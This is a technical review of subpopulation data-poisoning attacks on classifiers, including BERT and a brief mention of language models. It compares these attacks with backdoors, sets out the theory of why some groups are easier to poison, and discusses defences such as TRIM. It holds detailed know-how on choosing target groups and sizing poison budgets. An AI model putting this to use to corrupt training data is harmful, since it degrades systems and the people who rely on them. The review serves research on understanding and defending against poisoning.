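| Dataset | Target group, top 5 | Other users, top 5 | Other users, top 10 |
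|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam, 3,753 users | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

How well the attack stays inside the target group depends on how many recommendations are counted. It's fairly well contained in the top five, but on Steam more than half of the other users had the promoted items in their top ten. Earlier attacks did worse on the larger film dataset, where those that reached the whole target group also put the items in the top five of between 32% and 100% of other users. Yan and colleagues explain that people's tastes overlap, which makes it hard to promote an item to only one group. These percentages measure exposure rather than errors, so they can't be compared with the target damage on photographs.

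The highest success rates on images come from *(A)iSpy*, the 2026 attack through compromised training software. It divided three standard image datasets into 40 clusters each and tested three network designs on every dataset. The poisoned networks gave the attacker's chosen label to between 96% and 100% of the test images in the targeted cluster, up from close to 0% before the attack. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Because this attacker changes the cluster's existing labels, few correct labels remain to counteract the poisoning. The 61.6 points on CIFAR-10 are a better guide to what an outsider who can only add examples could achieve.

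Nobody appears to have published a test of a subpopulation attack on a current large language model or on a model that handles both images and text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers, and most of the attacks they describe rely on a trigger. Its classification also allows for subpopulation attacks, in which the attacker chooses the affected inputs by a rule, such as every text that discusses politics, and does not modify them when the model is in use.

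The closest experiments in the review concern opinions. In one, between 100 and 500 politically slanted answers were enough to shift a language model's responses, and the slant spread to subjects not covered by the poisoned examples. If an attacker wanted to affect only one subject, that spread would be collateral damage. Measuring it would require a new definition, because both measures count wrong labels and a written answer usually has no single right label.

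## How attacking a group differs from attacking one input or planting a trigger

Success rates for different kinds of poisoning are hard to compare because the attackers want different inputs to fail. Four questions bring out the differences ("at test time" means once the classifier is in use):

| Attack | Which inputs fail? | Must the attacker know them beforehand? | Must the attacker alter them at test time? | Does the effect reach unseen inputs? |
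|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All kinds | No | No | Yes |
| Targeted | One or a few chosen inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Backdoor | Any input with the trigger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subpopulation | Members of a chosen group | No, a rule for the group is enough | No | Yes |

Jagielski and colleagues make a similar comparison and conclude that theirs is the only attack that leaves inputs unaltered, reaches unseen inputs, works on images, text and tables, and doesn't require the victim's exact training data. The comparison omits availability attacks, which also leave inputs unaltered and reach unseen ones. It includes two backdoors with natural-looking triggers, one that adds reflections of light to photographs and another that adds features such as certain faces. Both require the attacker to alter inputs at test time.

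### Each attack as a pair of distributions

Jagielski and colleagues also describe each attack by two distributions. The attacker wants errors on inputs from $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$ and unchanged accuracy on inputs from $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the natural distribution of the data, the pairs are:

| Attack | $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$ | $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | $\mathcal{D}$ | None |
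| Targeted | The chosen inputs | $\mathcal{D}$ without the chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | $\mathrm{Pert}(\mathcal{D})$ | $\mathcal{D}$ |
| Subpopulation | $\mathcal{D}$ where $\mathcal{F}(x)=1$ | $\mathcal{D}$ where $\mathcal{F}(x)=0$ |

$\mathrm{Pert}$ is the function that adds the trigger to an input.

Widening the filter moves inputs from $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$ to $\mathcal{D}_{targ}$. This gives the line described earlier, from a targeted attack on one input to an availability attack, where nothing is left to protect. (The single-input end needs some care. One exact photograph has a probability of practically zero, so an average over $\mathcal{D}$ says nothing about it, and researchers score the chosen photograph directly.)

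A backdoor doesn't fit anywhere on this line, because no way of splitting $\mathcal{D}$ produces its pair. If the trigger is a yellow square in the corner, a filter that accepts only photographs with the square accepts practically nothing in $\mathcal{D}$. A filter that accepts the original photographs, without the square, selects inputs the backdoored model should still get right. The backdoor attacker wants the model to recognise a cat without the square and fail on the same cat with it, while a subpopulation attacker wants the model to fail on the unmodified photograph.

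This difference affects how many poisons each attacker needs. In a subpopulation attack, the poisons compete with correctly labeled examples from the same group. Ordinary training data contain no correctly labeled photographs with the yellow square, so the poisons in a trigger attack have no such competition, and the poisoning rate α would have a denominator of zero.

### Why a group is more than a list of targets

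A targeted attack is designed to leave similar inputs alone, even if an attacker tries to hit a group by running it on many members at once. If the classifier also fails on a second, nearly identical photograph, that failure is an unwanted side effect for a targeted attacker but a success for a subpopulation attacker.

An attack made for a single image can have little effect on other images of the same object. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* used the Witches' Brew method to make poisons against one photograph of a car, then tested the poisoned model on photographs taken from all around the car. The attack did well mainly when the range of test angles included the angle of the original photograph.

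*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) tested its method on up to 16 CIFAR-10 images at once. The targets were chosen at random from a single class, and the attack succeeded on a target if the model gave it the attacker's chosen label.

| Targets | Training images altered | Success per target | Average number of targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 4% | 95% | 0.95 |
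| 4 | 4% | 65% | 2.60 |
| 8 | 4% | 26% | 2.05 |
| 16 | 4% | 18% | 2.90 |

With 4% of the training set altered in both cases, making the list of targets 16 times longer raised the number of hits only from about one to about three, partly because each target got a smaller share of the poisons. The targets evidently also interfere with each other, since the success rate fell even when the researchers altered another 1% of the images for each extra target. It was 90% for one target, 65% for four, 44% for five and 31% for six.

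A simplified calculation suggests why. The gradient direction that Witches' Brew matches has to serve all the targets at once. Suppose there are $T$ targets, each with a gradient of the same length, and every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of $\rho$ (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The natural compromise is the average gradient, whose cosine similarity with each target's own gradient is

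$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)\rho}{T}}$$

For 16 targets with unrelated gradients ($\rho=0$), this is only 0.25, so the compromise has little effect on any of them. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the value rises to 0.73. A list of similar images should therefore be easier to attack than a list of unrelated ones.

The Witches' Brew experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, described earlier, tests this prediction. They attacked 24 lists of each kind, altered 500 training images each time, and averaged the results over eight trained models. The table gives the percentage of targets that the models misclassified:

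| Attacks averaged | Targets from one cluster | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful | 95.1 | 30.0 |
| Best 5 | 38.2 | 15.3 |
| Best 10 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| All 24 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

The overall averages support the prediction, but only some clusters were much easier to attack than random lists, and most were no easier. Excluding the ten best attacks leaves an average of about 4% for the other 14, whether or not the targets came from clusters.

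Jagielski and colleagues also don't report how many of these images an unpoisoned model would get wrong. The clean ResNet-18 networks that Geiping and colleagues tested misclassified about 8% of CIFAR-10's test images. If any wrong label counted as a success here, ordinary mistakes could account for much of the 7.2%.

The experiment on dog photographs by Jagielski and colleagues is even smaller, with only ten lists for each way of choosing targets. They used influence functions to adjust each poisoned image for up to 2,000 steps. The best attack of each kind fooled the model on all 30 photographs. As given earlier, the best five attacks averaged 60% for clusters and 24% for random lists, so the other four averaged 50% and 5%.

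Complete successes also took fewer steps on cluster lists than on random ones, 250 (about 30 minutes) compared with 380 (about 45 minutes). But an average of 24% over five attacks means that at most one attack on a random list succeeded completely, and the cluster average allows at most three, so the difference in speed could easily be chance. The difference in success is larger, but it's weak evidence on its own because there were only ten lists of each kind and the results cover only the best five.

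Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, tested poisoning attacks on increasingly broad targets. Their method simulates two training steps on 24 partly trained networks and adjusts the poisons to bring the target closer to the wrong label. Altering 1% of the training set to attack a single image worked 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. They then targeted more than ten altered copies of one image, five different images, the whole bird class, and finally every class. The attacks on one or five images had success rates in the double digits, but the attacks on all birds or all classes raised the error rate by only a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that a broader target places more constraints on the poisons. They didn't test a group of similar inputs smaller than a whole class, which is what a subpopulation attack would target.

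In all of these experiments except perhaps the one on dogs, the attacker had to use correctly labeled poisons, so the low success rates on long lists of targets don't show that lists are always hard to attack. An attacker who controls the labels can add every target to the training data with a wrong label, even if the targets are unrelated. Making unseen inputs fail too is harder, but label flipping can do it for a group of similar inputs.

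### Green cars and sunglasses

A subpopulation attack is harder to distinguish from a backdoor when the trigger is a natural feature. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds. They call this a semantic backdoor because the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to unmodified inputs that have a certain feature. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) also uses green cars as its example of a semantic backdoor. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) gives "in-distribution backdoor" as another name.

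Despite these names, green cars fit the definition of a subpopulation attack better. *Hammer and Anvil* describes a backdoor attacker as minimizing the sum of two losses, one on benign examples and one on backdoored examples. A model can have a low loss on both when the trigger is a yellow square. But with green cars, the benign examples include green cars labeled "car" and the backdoored ones include green cars labeled "bird", so no model can do well on both. The attacker has to remove green cars from $\mathcal{D}_{clean}$, which gives the pair for a subpopulation attack.

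The attack also worked on unseen inputs. CIFAR-10 has 30 photographs of green cars, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained on 27 of them and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three. This is a very small test, because all the test images came from three photographs. But it does mean that Jagielski and colleagues were wrong to claim, as mentioned earlier, that Bagdasaryan and colleagues held out no green cars.

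The experiment is a poor guide to what poisoned data can do. In federated learning, a server averages the participants' changes to the shared model, and the attacker multiplied theirs by 100 so that the averaging wouldn't cancel them out. Right after the attack, the model labeled almost all the test images "bird", but the effect gradually faded. Poisoning data alone failed completely when the attacker took part in only one round. With repeated attacks, data poisoning required control of 20% of the participants to match what the stronger method achieved with 1%. The researchers had also removed green cars from everyone else's data, so the model saw no correctly labeled examples that could offset the wrong labels.

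Bagdasaryan and colleagues also count a special hat that only the attacker owns as a semantic trigger. Because the hat appears only in photographs where the attacker has put it there, this is an ordinary backdoor with a physical trigger. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack that uses image-editing software to add black sunglasses to people in photographs. This is also a backdoor, since the test photographs come from $\mathrm{Pert}(\mathcal{D})$. But if the model also fails on people who were actually wearing black sunglasses, it fails on a natural subpopulation. Finding out whether it does requires testing on unedited photographs.

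### One object from many angles

An attack on one particular car has to work on many inputs, because the car looks different in every photograph. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* therefore replaces the single target image of a standard targeted attack with a distribution, $\mathcal{V}_t$, of all the ways the object might appear. The attacker gets a few samples from this distribution, and the researchers test the attack on others.

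When the attacker knew ten views instead of one, Witches' Brew gradient matching succeeded on 82% of the unseen views against a victim using ResNet-18, and the researchers' improved version succeeded on 90%. The researchers also photographed five everyday objects, including a cup and a keyboard, in two scenes. Given 20 photographs of an object, the attacker succeeded on 55% of the remaining photographs.

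Real variety in the photographs seems to matter, because success on unseen views fell when the researchers instead added random crops and flips of the known photographs. The altered copies in the MetaPoison experiment therefore don't show how well that attack would work on a real object seen from a new angle.

By the four questions, this is a subpopulation attack, since the inputs are unaltered and the attacker hasn't seen them all. It also meets the requirement that members lie close together under some distance. It fits the formal definition less well, because a subpopulation has to be part of $\mathcal{D}$. The car photographs came from a separate dataset, and CIFAR-10 presumably contains no pictures of those particular cars. The bird species experiment has the same problem, though the researchers do call it subpopulation poisoning.

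### Rare inputs as triggers

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, attack inputs that are natural but very unusual. They call a set of labeled examples a $p$-edge-case set if every input in it satisfies

$$P_X(x)\le p$$

for some small $p>0$, where $P_X$ is the distribution of inputs. In one test, they taught a federated CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, the model had to read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. The original datasets contain no Southwest planes and none of these sevens.

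The definition requires the inputs to be rare but doesn't require them to be similar. A plane in unusual colors and a horse photographed upside down could belong to the same set, even though no useful distance measure would group them. The attacker's formal goal is also to get a chosen label for each example in the set, so this is a targeted attack on a list of inputs. Southwest planes are both rare and similar, so an attack on all of them, including unseen ones, would be a subpopulation attack on a tiny group.

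Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when correct labels compete with the wrong ones. At first, only the attacker had edge-case examples. The researchers then gave honest participants half of them, and later 90%, with correct labels. If each example carried equal weight, these splits would correspond to poisoning rates of 1 and 1/9. The attack weakened in all five tasks as the honest share grew, although it was still fairly strong at an even split. Rare inputs make good targets largely because few people have correctly labeled examples of them.

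### What each attacker has to pay

The main advantage of a subpopulation attack over a backdoor is that the attacker doesn't need access to inputs at test time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that an attacker with this access doesn't need a pixel-pattern backdoor, because they could fool an unpoisoned model with small changes to the input. This seems too strong, since calculating those changes usually requires some knowledge of the finished model, while a backdoor attacker can reuse the same sticker. But the attacker often can't change the input at all, for example when it comes from a camera in somebody else's car.

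However, the subpopulation attacker usually has to control labels. Clean-label attacks on groups exist, but the one on bird species required altering about 500 images. The number of poisons needed also grows with the size of the group. At a poisoning rate of 1, attacking a group that makes up 10% of a training set of 25,000 images takes 2,500 poisons. A backdoor can affect any number of inputs without this increase in poisons, because its trigger is absent from the clean data.

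Jagielski and colleagues present the small number of poisons as an advantage over backdoors, which they say need around 10% or 20% of the training data. That figure is too high as a general requirement, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning a small fraction of the data was enough to plant a backdoor.

In an example from Geiping and colleagues, a security system classifies pictures of luggage, and an attacker wants it to accept one particular bag as safe. A targeted attack could work well against a known picture of the bag, but the system will take a new picture. A backdoor could work if the attacker can put a sticker on the bag unnoticed, and it lets them choose when to use the attack. A subpopulation attack on similar bags requires neither the exact picture nor a sticker. However, the model usually still classifies some members of even the worst-hit groups correctly,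 and the attacker's bag could be one of them. The system would also start accepting other people's dangerous bags of the same kind, which gives its operators more chances to discover the attack.

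## Why some groups are easier to poison than others

At the same poisoning rate, a classifier loses most of its accuracy on some groups and hardly any on others. A simple theory predicts that it will fail on any group once the group's poisoned examples outnumber its clean ones. Real models deviate from this prediction, which accounts for much of the variation between groups.

### Data as a mixture of groups

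Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, modeled the data in each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show different species from different angles, some close up and some against the sky. If subpopulation $i$ has the distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$ and makes up a share $\gamma_i$ of the data, the whole distribution is

$$\mathcal{D}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathcal{D}_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i=1$$

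In real image and text data, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a "long tail". Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations, in which the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples will be the only ones from their subpopulations.

A learner has little other evidence about those rare subpopulations. To classify them correctly, it has to memorize individual labels, including some wrong ones, because it can't distinguish a useful rare example from a worthless one. In this example, a learner that doesn't fit those labels has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable.

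Feldman was explaining ordinary accuracy, but the result also implies a security weakness. A learner that does well on rare inputs has to rely on very few labels, and an attacker can outnumber those with a small number of poisoned examples.

### Outvoting a group

Jagielski and colleagues turned this into a theorem about poisoning. They assume each input belongs to exactly one of $k$ groups and that the learner is given that group. A learner is locally dependent if its prediction for an input depends only on the training labels in that input's group. With two classes, if the learner minimizes its number of mistakes, it must give every group its majority label.

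The argument then takes five steps:

1. Suppose a group's clean data contain $c$ correct labels and $w$ wrong ones, with $c>w$. The learner gives the whole group the correct label.
2. The attacker adds $m$ examples from the group, all with the wrong label. There are now $w+m$ wrong labels against $c$ correct ones.
3. When $m=c-w+1$, the wrong label has a majority of one, and the learner misclassifies the entire group.
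4. No labels outside the group have changed, so no other predictions change. The collateral damage is zero.
5. The attacker therefore never needs more than one poison beyond the group's number of clean examples. The smallest of $k$ groups has at most $n/k$ examples, because $k$ groups that were all larger than that would add up to more than $n$.

If a classifier labels each group by majority vote, and 10,000 correctly labeled training examples are split into 100 equal groups, an attacker needs 101 poisoned examples to change a group's label, or about 1% of the training set.

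The limit in the published theorem is $n/k$, which can be one poison too few. The proof adds a label-flipped copy of every example in the group, which always produces a tie. If the clean data already contain a wrong label, the attacker can save at least one poison by giving all the poisons the same label, so $n/k$ is enough.

Jagielski and colleagues call this an impossibility result. The poisoned dataset is identical to one in which the attacker's labels are right and the others are mistakes, so no learner can tell the two apart from the data alone. (A defender who has other information isn't bound by this.)

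When the groups have unequal sizes, $n/k$ can be far too high an estimate for the smallest one. The theorem's second part instead uses the smallest group's share of the distribution, written here as $\gamma$ (the paper uses $\alpha$, which is the poisoning rate here). That group has $\gamma n$ training examples on average. According to the paper, fewer than $2\gamma n$ poisons are enough with probability at least $1-\exp(-\gamma n/2)$.

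That exponent is wrong. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count $X$ is likely to exceed its average $\mu$:

$$\Pr[X>(1+\delta)\mu]<\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2\mu}{2+\delta}\right)$$

The paper prints the denominator as $2\delta$, which is 2 when $\delta=1$. The correct denominator is 3 at that value, so the guarantee should be $1-\exp(-\gamma n/3)$. In the paper's example, where a group makes up 1% of the distribution and there are 1,000 training examples, this correction lowers the guaranteed probability that 20 poisons are enough from 99.3% to 96.4%. The exact probability that the group has at most 20 members is above 99.8%, so the error hardly matters to the argument.

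Gupta and colleagues prove a version in which the attacker flips existing labels and can choose any group. They show that $2\gamma n$ flips succeed with a probability of at least $1-\exp(-9\gamma n/5)$. This budget is odd because it is twice the group's average size, and flipping just over half of a correctly labeled group is enough. Their method also yields a smaller budget of $\gamma n$ flips, which is enough with a probability of at least $1-\exp(-\gamma n/3)$.

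### Do real models vote by group?

Feldman defined a weaker property than local dependence, called coupling. Take a training example $x$ whose subpopulation appears $\ell$ times in the training set, and let $x'$ be a random member of the same subpopulation. A learner is coupled if

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(h(x),\,h(x')\big)\le 1-\lambda_\ell$$

Here $h(x)$ is the distribution of predictions for $x$ over the randomness of training. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If $\lambda_\ell=1$, the learner treats the training example and the rest of its group identically.

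Feldman shows that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier has this property when the members of each group are closer to one another than to anything outside the group. Linear classifiers also have it, under conditions that require more dimensions than training examples. The proof therefore doesn't cover the VGG-16 last layer trained on faces, which had fewer features than training images. For deep networks, Feldman argues only that coupling is likely, because their last layers behave somewhat like both kinds of classifier. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings extend to more typical datasets.

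Coupling also isn't enough for the theorem, because the learner must be free to change one group's label without changing another's. A program that labels every input "car" treats the members of each group identically, but nobody can poison it. Gupta and colleagues overlook this case when they write that perfect coupling amounts to local dependence. A linear classifier often can't change one group's label separately either, as the earlier example of cars on a line showed.

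The measured damage doesn't fit a strict majority vote either. If every group voted as a block, a correctly labeled group would be unharmed at a poisoning rate of 0.5 and would be entirely misclassified at a rate of 2. Instead, the worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters on a fine-tuned VGG-16 lost 29 percentage points of accuracy at the lower rate and only 63 at the higher one. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't always make decisions for a whole group.

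One likely reason is that the attacker and the model group inputs differently. Feldman points out that subpopulations needn't match human categories, since they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. A cluster chosen by the attacker may contain several of the model's smaller groups, some of which receive more poisoned examples than others. An annotated group, such as people over 60, may be spread across many of the model's groups that also contain correctly labeled younger people.

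### Resistance from the rest of the data

Rose and colleagues studied what happens when a model can't treat groups separately. They attacked linear support vector machines and defined a group's difficulty as

$$\frac{\text{fewest poisons that made the model misclassify half the group}}{\text{number of clean examples in the whole training set}}$$

This is an absolute budget, since it doesn't depend on the size of the group. They estimated it with the model-targeted attack described earlier.

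In the first experiment, they generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets, varying the distance between the two classes and the share of random labels. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the members of each cluster that had one particular label. They excluded groups in which the clean model already misclassified at least half the members, which left 12,317 groups.

Groups were generally easier to attack when the classes overlapped, because many points then lie close to the decision boundary and a small shift in it is enough to misclassify them. In one such dataset, the hardest of the four groups illustrated took 70 poisons for 2,000 clean examples, or 3.5%. When the classes were far apart, the attacks were harder on average and the differences between groups were much larger. In one well-separated dataset, the groups illustrated took from just over 5% to just under 36% as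 many poisons as clean examples.

Two groups in that dataset were about the same size and the same distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, yet one took twice as many poisoned points to attack as the other. Across all the synthetic groups, neither size nor the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group correlated strongly with how hard the group was to attack. Closeness to the boundary, which Jagielski and colleagues had suggested might make a group easier to attack, doesn't help the attacker much if correctly labeled points surround the group.

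The best predictor was a gap in loss. As before, $S(\theta)$ is a model's total loss on the clean data. Write $\theta_c$ for the clean model and $\theta_p$ for any of the attack's target models that misclassify at least half the group. The predictor is

$$\min_{\theta_p}\big[S(\theta_p)-S(\theta_c)\big]$$

A small gap means that some model can fail on the group and still fit the other data well. The gap is the extra loss on the group's own clean examples plus the extra loss on everything else. The second part is zero for a locally dependent learner, but it can be much larger than the first for a linear classifier, because moving a flat boundary past one group usually moves it past other inputs too.

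The correlation is partly built in, however, because the attack steers the victim toward one of these failing models, and the numerator of the earlier lower bound on the number of poisons is the same kind of gap. The predictor is also hard to compute, since the researchers had to use label flipping to generate the failing models. It is more useful for explaining why an attack needs many poisons than for predicting how many it will need.

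Rose and colleagues then attacked groups of low earners in the census data, each defined by up to three annotations. Of the 4,338 groups, 2,736 required at least one poison. The loss gap was again the only one of the four measures with a strong correlation.

They also looked for an explanation that a person could recognise. For each group, they calculated the share of high earners among all the people who matched its description. High earners already have the label the attacker wants, so a higher share should make the attack easier. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, those with a higher share did tend to be easier to attack. But difficulty still varied widely among groups with shares between 20% and 30%.

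Small changes in a group's description could also make a large difference to its difficulty. Women in clerical jobs had a difficulty of 0.02 if their relationship status was "unmarried" and 0.07 if it was "not in family", or roughly 310 and 1,100 poisons for a training set of 15,682 records. An attacker would have had trouble guessing this difference from the descriptions.

### Larger models suffer more

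If a flat boundary protects a group by tying it to its neighbours, a more flexible model should give less protection. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 1,626 poisoning experiments on annotated groups. They used three datasets:

- **Adult**, the census data, with 63 groups. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks of several sizes.
- **CivilComments**, 269,037 training comments that the model classifies as toxic or not, with 32 groups. The models were four versions of BERT.
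- **CelebA**, 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, in which the model predicts gender. The models were three ResNets with 11, 26 and 45 million parameters.

At a rate of $\alpha$, the attacker flips a fraction $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the group's labels, so half at a rate of 1 and two thirds at a rate of 2. The table shows how much higher the average target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest. These appear to be relative increases, so 50% would mean 30 points of damage instead of 20.

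| Dataset | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | 0% | 22% |

The trend is clear on the census data and weak on the photographs. Larger models usually start with higher accuracy, so their accuracy can fall further, but Gupta and colleagues report that they often ended up less accurate than smaller models too. After poisoning at a rate of 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than the much smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 groups of comments. That is suggestive, though 32 coin tosses would give at least 21 heads about once in 18 attempts.

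The difference between models is much larger for mid-sized groups than the averages suggest. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, flipping about 209 labels (a rate of 2, less than 0.1% of the training set) lowered accuracy by 2 points for BERT Tiny and 82 points for BERT Medium. For the largest groups in CivilComments, the models differed by only about 2 points.

Gupta and colleagues explain that larger models memorize more and so come closer to local dependence. In their synthetic experiment, only the larger networks bent their boundaries around the poisoned group, which supports this explanation. The evidence from real data is less direct because the versions of BERT differ in training as well as size. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that larger language models are generally more vulnerable to backdoors, except in the Gemma-2 family.

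### Does the size of the group matter?

Published results seem to conflict on how a group's size affects how easy it is to poison. According to the theorem, small groups are the easiest to attack. Rose and colleagues found no strong link between size and difficulty. Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups were easier to poison: the group of 314 comments lost 48 points on average across the four models, while a group of 5,541 lost 79. The smallest groups lost only about 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

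Much of the conflict disappears once the budgets are put on the same scale. Rose and colleagues counted poisons as a share of the whole training set, while Gupta and colleagues set the number of flipped labels in proportion to the group. Suppose that an attack takes 200 poisons whatever the size of the group:

| | Group of 50 | Group of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons needed under the theorem | 51 (α ≈ 1) | 501 (α ≈ 1) |
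| Poisons needed if size makes no difference | 200 (α = 4) | 200 (α = 0.4) |

In the second row, an attacker who always uses a rate of 2 succeeds against the group of 500 and fails against the group of 50. A researcher who uses an absolute budget would report that group size doesn't matter, while one who uses a budget relative to group size would report that larger groups are easier to poison. The two experimental results are therefore compatible, but the theorem contradicts both.

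A rough formula shows what the theorem leaves out. Suppose the attacker needs $g$ poisons to match the group's own clean examples and another $r$ to overcome the resistance of the data around it. The poisoning rate needed is

$$\alpha\approx\frac{g+r}{g}=1+\frac{r}{g}$$

The theorem covers the case where $r=0$. Suppose instead that $r$ is 1,000 for a small model and 100 for a large one. At a rate of 2, an attack succeeds only if $g$ is greater than $r$. The attack therefore fails in both models for groups with fewer than 100 members, succeeds only in the large model for groups between 100 and 1,000, and succeeds in both for groups above 1,000. These numbers are invented, but Gupta and colleagues describe the same three bands.

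A group that is easier to poison in this relative sense can still require many flipped labels. The largest CelebA group has 60,026 photographs, and a rate of 2 means flipping about 40,000 labels, a quarter of the training set. The 209 flips that did so much damage to the comments about Buddhists would change under 4% of the labels in the group of 5,541. For an attacker with a fixed number of poisons, the best target is probably the smallest group that the model can treat separately.

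Whether a small group is easy to poison seems to depend on how the attacker defines it. The five worst-hit clusters of faces on the fine-tuned VGG-16 lost 38.5 points with an average of only 38 poisons each, a rate of 1. Gupta and colleagues' smallest annotated groups lost far less at twice that rate. The comparison is uneven, because the first figure covers the worst five of 100 clusters and the second is an average, and because the clusters were a larger share of a much smaller training set. But using 50 clusters or 400 made little difference to the damage, although the average group size changes eightfold. The theorem predicts this for a relative budget. Clusters are groups that a network already separates, so they should be easier to poison than annotated groups.

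Differences in label may also explain part of the size effect on CivilComments. The five smallest groups all consist of toxic comments, and the nine largest of non-toxic ones. Most of the training comments are non-toxic, so a clean model probably classifies those more accurately. Target damage can't exceed the clean model's accuracy on a group, so this would lower the maximum possible damage to the toxic groups. Comparing groups with the same label and similar clean accuracy would separate this effect from that of size.

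### Which single inputs are hardest to poison?

Recent work on targeted attacks asks the same question about individual inputs. Xu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on clean data and recorded how consistently they classified each test photograph during training. With $M$ training runs of $N$ passes through the data, the score for a photograph $x$ with the true label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f_{m,n}(x)=y\big)$$

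EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy, and $f_{m,n}$ is the model after pass $n$ of run $m$. The researchers used 100 runs of 40 passes, so each score averages 4,000 predictions. They then used the Witches' Brew method to attack the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring photographs in each class. For planes, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the high-scoring photographs and 94% on the low-scoring ones.

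The finished model's confidence could not replace the EPA score as a predictor of vulnerability. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on photographs with very high EPA scores and an average confidence of 99.85%. They succeeded about 90% of the time on another set with lower EPA scores but higher confidence, 99.99%. This fits the finding by Rose and colleagues that a clean model's final accuracy and loss are poor predictors of a group's vulnerability.

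In a test on ten photographs of each kind, attacks on the high-scoring photographs used fifty times as much poison as attacks on the low-scoring ones and had a similar success rate. Altering 5% of the training set gave a success rate of 73% on the high-scoring photographs, while altering 0.1% gave 70% on the low-scoring ones.

The score works best at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for Witches' Brew. Some low-scoring photographs were trivially easy targets because a clean model already gave them the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues mention removing such cases only from a separate comparison of wrong labels.

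On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the score didn't predict vulnerability consistently. In one test, Witches' Brew succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-scoring photographs and 25% against low-scoring ones, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which left the models underfitted and their predictions erratic.

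Nobody appears to have tested whether a cluster's average score predicts how easily an attacker can poison it. The result for single photographs makes this plausible, but the average does not reflect the correctly labeled data around the cluster, and that data mattered most in the experiments on linear models.

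## Finding the poisons or limiting their effect

Most defences look for unusual training examples, such as those with a high loss, an odd position in feature space or a label that disagrees with nearby labels. A subpopulation attack can make the poisons look ordinary and the targeted group's clean examples look unusual.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, SEVER, activation clustering and spectral signatures against subpopulation attacks. Researchers have tested the other defences described here only against other kinds of attack, so the effect of those defences on subpopulation attacks is inferred.

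### What the impossibility theorem rules out

According to the theorem in the previous section, a locally dependent learner can't protect a group once the poisons outnumber the group's correct labels. A filter followed by ordinary training counts as a single learner, so adding a filter doesn't help if the filter also evaluates each group using only that group's own labels.

Jagielski and colleagues point out two ways around the problem. One is to use a learner that isn't locally dependent. If one cluster of cars resembles other cars, such a learner can use the other cars' labels to reject the label "truck" for the cluster. But it may also reject correct labels in a group that really is an exception, and Feldman's argument about rare subpopulations suggests that this lowers accuracy.

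The other way around this problem is to use information from outside the training set, such as labels that trusted people have checked. A few checked labels from the attacked group can show which of the two labelings is right.

The theorem also doesn't apply to smaller attacks. At a poisoning rate of 0.5, most labels in the group are still correct, and a filter could use that majority to find the poisons.

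### Dropping examples that the model fits badly

TRIM relies on loss. The defender trains a model on all the data, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and retrains on those. They then recalculate the loss of every example, including the ones they dropped, and repeat until the selection stops changing. Jagielski and colleagues allowed at most five rounds. They also told TRIM exactly how many poisons to remove, which a real defender wouldn't know. (A similar defence called ILTM becomes identical to TRIM when applied to general models.)

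Their synthetic example shows how this can fail. The attacker adds 30 mislabeled points to the second of three groups, each of which has 20 clean points. A logistic regression model trained on this data favors the wrong label in that group, so the group's 20 clean points have a high loss and the poisons have a low one. If TRIM has to drop 30 points, it will tend to start with those 20. The next model is then trained on almost nothing but wrong labels in that group and does even worse on it.

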